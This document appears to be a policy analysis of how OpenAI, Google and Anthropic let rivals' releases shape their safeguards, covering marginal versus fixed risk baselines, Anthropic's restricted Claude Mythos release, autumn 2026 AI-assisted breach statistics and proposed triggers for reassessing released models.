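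If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a developer has to decide whether its own safeguards still achieve anything. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company might relax its requirements in this situation. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

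Google considers rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The passage describing this argument does not require Google to announce when it relies on it, or to stay more protective than its rivals.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, it stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in a personal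 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

Some of Anthropic's plans apply regardless of what rivals do, such as keeping its current protections against models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

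| Developer | What it examines beyond its own models | Can a rival's release lead to weaker safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rivals' models that cross its thresholds, and their safeguards | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Google | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards; past incidents and their severity | In effect, because a weakly protected rival lowers the added risk that Google counts |
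| Anthropic | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards, if marginal risk is part of its case for going ahead | It has no specific clause, but it can go ahead when industry-wide risk is high |

If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It must also publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Publishing this makes the company's argument easier for outsiders to challenge, but does not limit how much risk the company may accept.

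OpenAI's conditions for weakening safeguards are the strictest of the three. If its safeguards still prevent much harm after the rival's release, relaxing them would increase the overall risk, so the framework forbids it. But OpenAI does not give a figure for what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. These conditions may also change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

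When the three companies assess the surrounding ecosystem, they mostly look at other AI companies. None of them lists how well likely targets are defended among its criteria for accepting risk, although faster patching could reduce the harm as much as a better filter.

### The moving baseline

A developer can compare a new model with a fixed point in the past, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a static historical standard, or with the models already available, which it calls a marginal risk assessment. The baseline for a marginal risk assessment moves because each released model becomes part of the comparison for the next.

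Suppose ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk:

| Release | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% |
| Fifth | 5% | 28% |
| Tenth | 5% | 63% |

A developer that accepted any increase below 10% would approve all ten models. In the poorly defended country, yearly harm would rise from $8 million to about $13 million, even though no single decision looked dangerous. If five companies released two models each, every company could truthfully report that its models had added only about 10%.

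Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against competitors, they could weaken their standards together. An explicit limit on acceptable risk would make that weakening visible. But when Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions covered in that review.

With a fixed baseline and a limit of 25%, the fifth release would be the first to fail. That may seem unfair to the fifth company, whose model is no worse than the first company's. Rivals might also ignore the limit, so it works best as a rule for the whole industry. A fixed baseline can also exaggerate the danger if analysts forget that defences improve. If better defences cut risk by 5% after each release, total risk after ten releases would be about 2% lower than at the start.

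Developers could avoid both problems by reporting two figures: the risk added by the new release, and the current total risk compared with the total in a fixed year. A company could use the first to help decide whether to release its own model, and a government could use the second to help judge whether the industry as a whole needs stronger limits.

### When withholding a model prevents little harm

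Developers who favour the moving baseline can reasonably reply that withholding a model barely slows attackers who can already download an equally capable one. Withholding it also deprives defenders of a useful tool, so a company that refuses to release the model may not make anyone safer.

How many attacks withholding a model prevents depends on how many attackers would switch to an alternative. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new model for attacks if they could. If 900 of them would use an open model instead, withholding the new one stops at most 100. If only 400 would switch, it stops up to 600. The other 600 may not know about the open model or may lack the skill to run it. Equal benchmark scores therefore do not prove that two models are equally useful to criminals.

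Withholding a model gives defenders time to prepare if no comparable model is available yet. A six-month delay might prevent little harm if nobody uses it to prepare, but a great deal if software companies use it to fix security flaws.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic made this kind of decision in April 2026, when it chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's general policy did not require this decision. The July 2026 version has four capability thresholds, none of which concerns hacking.

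The evidence for restricting access was strong. The Firefox tests had shown that Mythos could do much more for an attacker than its predecessor could. According to Anthropic's account of its security tests, over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, so defenders were not ready.

Neither result shows how long the restriction should last. To decide that, Anthropic would need to know how fast companies fix flaws and how fast their customers install the fixes. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, companies fix 20 a week, and most users take another 14 weeks to install each fix. Most users would then have every fix after 64 weeks. If attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks, most users will have fixes for only 240 of the flaws. The developer would do better to start with the most dangerous flaws than to wait until all of them are fixed.

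A company that restricts its own model also cannot control what its rivals release. About five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, with similar limits on the most advanced hacking functions. But the time available to defenders depended on every developer, including any who might publish the weights of an equally capable model.

Restricted access also does little to protect a hospital until someone installs the fixes there, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. A developer that wants to tie a release to defenders' readiness should therefore measure whether hospitals have installed the fixes as well as whether software companies have produced them.

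### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

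Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

Breach reports count successful attacks that somebody noticed, so they cannot show whether attackers tried more often or succeeded more often. With invented numbers of attempts, several explanations fit equally well:

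| | Attempts per day | Success rate | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 650 | 1% | 6.5 |
| Autumn, if only attempts rose | 5,200 | 1% | 52 |
| Autumn, if only the success rate rose | 650 | 8% | 52 |
| Autumn, if both rose | 2,600 | 2% | 52 |

The British account suggests an increase in attempts, since it describes familiar attacks that had become cheaper. But repeated attempts can also make an attacker more effective against a particular target. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. A test that measured only the success rate per attempt would miss this effect.

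Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, and the British agency found that attackers used it, but neither source shows how many of the attacks would have happened without it. Reports could also have increased for other reasons. A single breach at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers, and publicity can make companies more likely to look for breaches and report them. New flaws in popular software could also have led to more attacks between spring and autumn.

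Researchers could get better evidence from decoy servers, which have no real users and exist only to attract attackers. If the decoys' defences stayed the same, researchers could measure changes in the number of attempts separately from changes in the success rate. To estimate AI's contribution, they could compare attacks before and after the police shut down a major reseller of model access. The comparison would be imperfect because some of the reseller's customers would find another seller.

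Even with these gaps, the attacks are a useful test of earlier methods. Breach reports rose eightfold, which fits better with the large increases that the human experts predicted than with the simulated experts' estimates, in which the most likely loss only about doubled as AI improved. The comparison is loose, because SaferAI estimated yearly ransomware losses rather than breach reports. The autumn reports also contain little evidence that gangs were as cautious as some of the human experts had expected.

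The attacks also support the earlier concern about capability thresholds for hacking. The British agency mostly saw known methods, so models well below the highest thresholds can evidently contribute to a lot of harm where defences are poor. The trade in resold access suggests that some criminals still get something from closed models that they can't get from free ones, so safeguards on closed models probably still prevent some attacks.

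### What should trigger a reassessment

A fixed schedule would have been too slow for Japan, where the number of breach reports rose eightfold within about half a year. Developers should also reassess when they observe a change in one of the assumptions behind a release:

| Observation | What may have changed | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or cheap retraining lets the model pass a test it used to fail | Probability of success | The model's capability rating |
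| Somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model | The baseline | Total risk, and how much harm the safeguards still prevent |
| A reliable jailbreak spreads, or criminals start reselling access | Number of actors | Filters, monitoring and identity checks |
| Attacks run far above the forecast | Attempts per actor | The scenario model and its inputs |
| Attacks succeed more often against the same defences | Probability of success | The estimated uplift |
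| War breaks out, or a national response team closes | All four factors | Risk in the affected country |
| Most users install fixes for the flaws the model can exploit | Probability of success | Whether to widen access |

Only the last of these is a reason to relax restrictions. A rival's release has probably raised the total risk, so a developer should check whether it has before treating the release as another reason.

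Developers should decide in advance which figures will trigger a reassessment, because people are tempted to explain away a bad month. For example, a company might agree to reassess its model if breach reports in any major market reach twice their usual monthly number. In October, Japan's reports would have passed that level in about eight days. The rule should not require proof that AI caused the rise, since proof could take months and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary review.

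Other organisations hold much of this information. A developer can see jailbreaks and suspicious accounts on its own servers, but it depends on regulators for breach reports and on software companies for patching rates. It could arrange for them to share this data before it releases the model, when it has the most reason to ask.

A developer's options after a trigger depend on how it released the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten filters or remove a function within hours. If it has published the weights, it can only warn defenders and help them prepare. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to consider how conditions could change over the period that people are likely to use the model.
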